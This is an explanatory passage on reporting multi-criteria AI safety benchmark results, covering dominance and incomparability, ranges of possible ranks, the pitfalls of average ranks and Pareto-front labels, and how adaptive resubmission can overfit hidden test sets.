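In the invented example, E has the lowest jailbreak rate but the highest rates of harmful compliance and knowing falsehood, which is enough to make it incomparable with all four other models. In their 2011 book on ranking with partial orders, Brüggemann and Patil call groups isolated in this way separated subsets and look for the indicators that cause the separation. In one of their case studies, which compares 21 mostly European nations on six indicators of child development, Italy and Portugal are separated from the rest, and they trace this to the indicators for family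 and education.

The third table lists the reversals, meaning the criteria on which each model leads, and gives the size of each lead in percentage points. An asterisk marks a lead that the tests don't establish.

| Pair | First model leads on | Second model leads on |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | jailbreak 4, action 2 | compliance 1, falsehood 1* |
| A, E | compliance 4, falsehood 4, action 1 | jailbreak 3 |
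| B, C | jailbreak 2*, action 1* | compliance 2, falsehood 2 |
| B, E | compliance 3, falsehood 3 | jailbreak 5 |
| C, E | compliance 5, falsehood 5 | jailbreak 7, action 1* |
| D, E | compliance 2, falsehood 2 | jailbreak 7, action 1* |

The sizes of the leads matter because even a tiny lead can make two models incomparable. C's only established lead over A is one point of harmful compliance. Readers can choose A if they think that point is too small to matter, or C if they think it matters a great deal, but they couldn't make that choice from a matrix that only marked the pair "incomparable". The table also shows that B and C are unresolved because neither of B's two leads is established.

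### Describing the result in words

A journalist would be wrong to summarize this report as "three models share first place". That implies A, C and E are tied, but A's harmful-compliance rate is a third of E's, and C's jailbreak rate is more than twice E's. It also suggests that a buyer loses nothing by picking any one of the three over the others, and that E is safer than B, which no result supports.

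An accurate version is longer:

> Among five models tested on four criteria, no model dominates A, C or E. A's failure rate is 1 to 4 points lower than E's on three criteria, but its jailbreak rate is 3 points higher. C has the lowest rate of harmful compliance but ties with D for the highest jailbreak rate.

If there is room for only one sentence, an accurate summary is "A is safer than B and D on these tests, and the choice between A, C and E depends on which failures matter most."

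The tie convention comes from *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (2024), which gives the same rank to items that are all pairwise incomparable. This works well if incomparability is transitive, because the items then fall into clear tiers. The paper requires a unique ranking only for orders of this kind and for orders without ties. The example has no clear tiers, because E could be placed with A and C at the top, with B in the middle or with D at the bottom without contradicting any score.

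A leaderboard with a single criterion has no incomparable pairs, but the order of some pairs can still be unknown. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ranks four models by the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Its testers found no such jailbreak for the top two models and estimate that finding one would cost more than \$14,000. This figure is only a lower bound for each model, so it is unknown which would cost more to jailbreak. FAR.AI adds that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

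### Possible ranks

Some readers will still want to know each model's place. The evaluator can report the range of places a model takes across all complete rankings that contradict none of the dominance relations, which are called linear extensions. Emmerich and Deutz note that a weighted sum with positive weights gives a linear extension, so these rankings include every ranking by such a weighted sum, apart from those with ties.

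If we treat the observed scores as exact, we can count the linear extensions. Without E, D must come last, because A, B and C all dominate it, and A must come before B. C can go anywhere before D, which leaves three rankings: C, A, B, D; A, C, B, D; and A, B, C, D. E is not comparable with any other model, so it can go in any of five positions in each ranking. That makes 15 linear extensions, out of 120 possible rankings of five models.

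We can calculate a model's range of possible ranks without listing all the rankings. If $u$ models dominate a given model and it dominates $l$ of the $n$ models, its best possible rank is $u+1$ and its worst is $n-l$. Model A dominates two models and no model dominates it, so it ranks between 1 and 3. The next table also shows how many of the 15 rankings have each model in each place.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Possible ranks | Average rank |
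|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1–3 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2–4 | 3.2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1–4 | 2.4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 4–5 | 4.8 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1–5 | 3.0 |

Uncertainty widens the rank ranges. If we keep only the three established relations, there are 25 linear extensions, and B could come last or D third. If the evaluator adds over-refusal as a criterion, all 120 rankings are possible, so every model's range is 1 to 5.

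In the HELM Safety table for six 2025 models, one model dominates the other in five of the 15 pairs. Of the 720 possible rankings, 66 are consistent with those five results. Across these 66, GPT-5 ranks between 1st and 3rd, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 1st and 5th, Llama 4 Maverick between 2nd and 6th, and Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 between 3rd and 6th. These ranges treat the rounded scores as exact.

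For larger groups, listing every ranking is impractical, since 20 mutually incomparable models have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. *An efficient data structure for counting all linear extensions of a poset* (2017) gives a shortcut that splits the rankings by which item comes last. In the example only D or E can be last. Twelve rankings end in D, and A's average rank among the other four models is then $5/3$. Three end in E, and A's average is then $4/3$. Therefore

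$$\text{average rank of A} = \frac{12}{15}\cdot\frac{5}{3} + \frac{3}{15}\cdot\frac{4}{3} = 1.6.$$

Repeating the step on smaller and smaller groups gives every average. When even this takes too long, researchers estimate the averages from a random sample of rankings, as *Sampling of multiple variables based on partial order set theory* (2019) describes.

### What average ranks assume

Brüggemann and Patil present such averages as a way to get a complete order without choosing weights, though they average heights, which are ranks counted from the bottom instead of the top. Their opening example is a European list of about 100,000 chemicals, where regulators must decide which to investigate first. An average rank suits that purpose because a mistake only delays an investigation. When someone chooses a model by its average rank, a mistake may last much longer.

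E's average rank of 3.0 tells us nothing about its safety. A model that is incomparable with every other model appears equally often in every position, so its average rank is always $(n+1)/2$, the middle of the table. E's average would still be 3.0 if it failed 90% of the tests for harmful compliance, knowing falsehood and unauthorised action, as long as it kept the lowest jailbreak rate. It would also be 3.0 if E's jailbreak and unauthorised-action rates fell to zero and the other two rates stayed the same. Yet a list ordered by average rank places E between C and B, which wrongly implies that E was found to be slightly safer than B.

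The full distribution is less misleading than the average. E comes first or second in six of the 15 rankings but last in three, while B comes first or second in three and never last. The evaluator should at least report the range beside the average and mark models that have no dominance relations.

Like COPA's ranks, these averages depend on which models are included. Suppose E's developer enters a slightly worse variant with rates of 7, 6, 10 and 3. Only E dominates the variant, and the variant dominates no other model. E's average improves to 2.3 because the variant always ranks below it, while C's worsens from 2.4 to 2.8. Adding a second variant with rates of 8, 7, 11 and 4 brings E to 2.0 and A to 2.1, so E now has the best average.

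An old result in voting theory shows that some failure of this kind was unavoidable. Gordienko and colleagues restate Arrow's theorem of 1950 for benchmarks, with criteria as the voters and models as the candidates. With at least three models and two criteria, no method that uses only the order of the scores can meet all of these conditions for every possible table:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking.
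- It puts one model above another if every criterion does.
- It doesn't let a single criterion always decide.
- Its comparison of two models doesn't depend on how the criteria rank any other model.

Averaging over linear extensions meets the first three conditions, so it must fail the fourth, and E's developer exploited that failure. Dominance meets the last three conditions but does not produce a complete ranking.

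The average also assumes that all 15 rankings are equally likely, and a different assumption that looks just as neutral gives a different order. Suppose people judge models by a weighted average of the four failure rates, and every set of weights is equally likely. C then beats A only if harmful compliance and knowing falsehood together have more than four times the weight of jailbreak success. E beats A only if jailbreak success has more than four thirds of the weight of those two criteria together. These conditions can't both hold, so A never comes third, although two of the 15 rankings put it there. Weighted averages of these rates can produce only nine of the 15 rankings, and some of the nine need a much narrower range of weights than others.

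| Model | Average rank if all 15 rankings are equally likely | Average rank if all weights are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| D | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| E | 3.0 | 3.4 |

B and E change places. The second column isn't more correct than the first, because it depends on the units of each criterion, and few people would consider putting nearly all the weight on one criterion as reasonable as spreading it evenly. An evaluator who has good reasons to limit the weights can apply those limits and report which pairs can then be ranked. Possible ranks belong in the standard report instead of average ranks because they require no such assumption about the weights.

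### The Pareto-front label

Once over-refusal was a criterion, all five models in the example were on the Pareto front, including D. With ten or more criteria, nearly every model in the table may be on it. A developer may still prefer to describe its model as "on the Pareto front", because that sounds like an achievement.

How many models the label excludes varies widely in practice. Shan and colleagues found the nondominated models in three collections of human votes on pairs of answers. The criteria are kinds of task, such as code and mathematics, and the fronts use the paper's stricter dominance rule. The last column gives the front size expected if the criteria were independent.

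| Collection | Criteria | Models | Models on the front | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-140K | 5 | 35 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Search-Arena-24K | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.9 |
| VisionArena-Battle | 8 | 12 | 3 | 11.6 |

Being on the first front is informative because 32 of the 35 models are not on it, whereas most models are on the second. All three fronts are smaller than they would be if the criteria were independent, presumably because scores on different kinds of task are positively correlated. Safety fronts may be larger if the criteria include over-refusal.

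Anyone who uses the label should therefore give the number of criteria, the number of models and the size of the front, so that readers can assess the claim, as in "one of three nondominated models out of 35, on five criteria". It is also useful to report how many models a given model dominates. In the example, A and E are both on the front, but A dominates two of the other four models and E dominates none.

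### When developers respond to published results

Detailed reports carry a risk of overfitting that a single number largely avoids. Developers use test results to decide what to change, and if they consult the same test often enough, they may end up with a model that does well on those particular prompts by luck, even if the prompts are kept secret. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask how large a hidden test set must be to stay accurate when developers adapt to results on several criteria.

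Allouah and Duchi credit Blum and Hardt with a well-known defence for a single score, the Ladder method, which publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. Records are rare, so developers learn little from the many submissions in between. With several criteria, there are many ways to be best. Suppose lower scores are better and three submissions score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. With equal weights, the second is a new record and the third isn't. If users may choose the weights, the third is also a record for someone who cares only about the second criterion, and its developer learns something from that.

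The main theorem describes how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to keep the best score accurate under every choice of weights after $k$ submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows in proportion to $\log k$. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times $\log k$, the required size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Between these two regimes, it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by about 32. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so an evaluator can't use it to calculate how many prompts a particular test needs.

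Allouah and Duchi prove that, with enough criteria, the $\sqrt{k}$ penalty remains even if the evaluator reveals only which model is approximately best.

They also attacked saved results from four benchmarks of language-model capability, with five to ten criteria each. The attack combined two existing models in many random ways and used the benchmark's feedback to build one final combination. The attacker saw either a new average whenever a submission set a record (scalar feedback), or the full profile of every submission that no earlier one dominated (Pareto feedback). A "false winner" is a final combination that comes first on the reused test but not on held-out questions. These are the rates over 250 trials:

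| Benchmark | Criteria | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| Average | | 0.952 | 0.485 |

No final combination came first on the held-out questions, so every win on the reused test was false. The difference between the two kinds of feedback fits the earlier arithmetic of dominance. If criteria were independent, 32,768 submissions, the most the attacker made, would include about 11 that beat all earlier ones on a single score, but about 1,500 that no earlier one dominated on five criteria. Publishing only nondominated profiles therefore still gives an attacker a lot of information.

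These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same weakness appears in ordinary development. They cite reassuring evidence for single scores, including an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. That evidence doesn't settle whether the same holds for many criteria, where developers have more results to respond to. Commercial pressure also gives some developers a reason to behave more like the attacker.

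The proposed remedy, Frontier Ladder, extends the Ladder method to several criteria. It publishes a new profile only if the submission improves on the best published value by a set margin under at least one permitted weighting. It also adds random noise to its decisions and to the published profiles. If users are limited to a small family of weightings, fewer submissions can qualify, and a smaller test may be enough.

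### Full disclosure and reusable tests

Frontier Ladder conflicts with the report recommended here. If it received the five invented models in alphabetical order, with a margin of 2 points and no noise, it would publish A and withhold B and D, which A dominates. It would also withhold C, whose largest lead over A on any criterion is one point. Readers would see results only for A and E. They wouldn't learn that C has half of A's harmful-compliance rate, and a company already using D would find no results for that model.

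For safety reports, that seems too much to give up. The danger comes from many rounds of feedback, and developers get few rounds when an evaluator tests a handful of released models each year. The danger is much greater if developers can submit hundreds of unreleased versions and see a full profile each time. An evaluator can therefore publish everything about released models and tell developers very little about unreleased ones. This doesn't help if the prompts are public, because developers can then run the test privately as often as they like.

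Evaluators can partly address this by dividing the prompts in two, giving developers feedback from one part and basing the published report on the other, held-out part. A large gap between the two results suggests that a model has been fitted to the first part. But splitting the prompts makes every comparison less precise, and nearly every pair in the example was unresolved with 500 prompts per criterion. The held-out part also becomes less useful over time, since developers learn something about it from each published report.

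The other partial answer is to replace the prompts. LiveBench regularly refreshes its questions to limit contamination. Allouah and Duchi's attack used one fixed snapshot from October 2024, so the high false-winner rates on LiveBench don't show that refreshing fails. But after each refresh, the evaluator has to rerun the older models, where that is still possible. Keeping some old prompts alongside the new ones shows whether a model does better on the prompts its developer has had time to learn from.

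Whichever method the evaluator uses, the report should state how many earlier results from the same prompts each developer had received. Two models with identical profiles deserve different degrees of trust if one developer had seen no earlier results and the other had seen two hundred.
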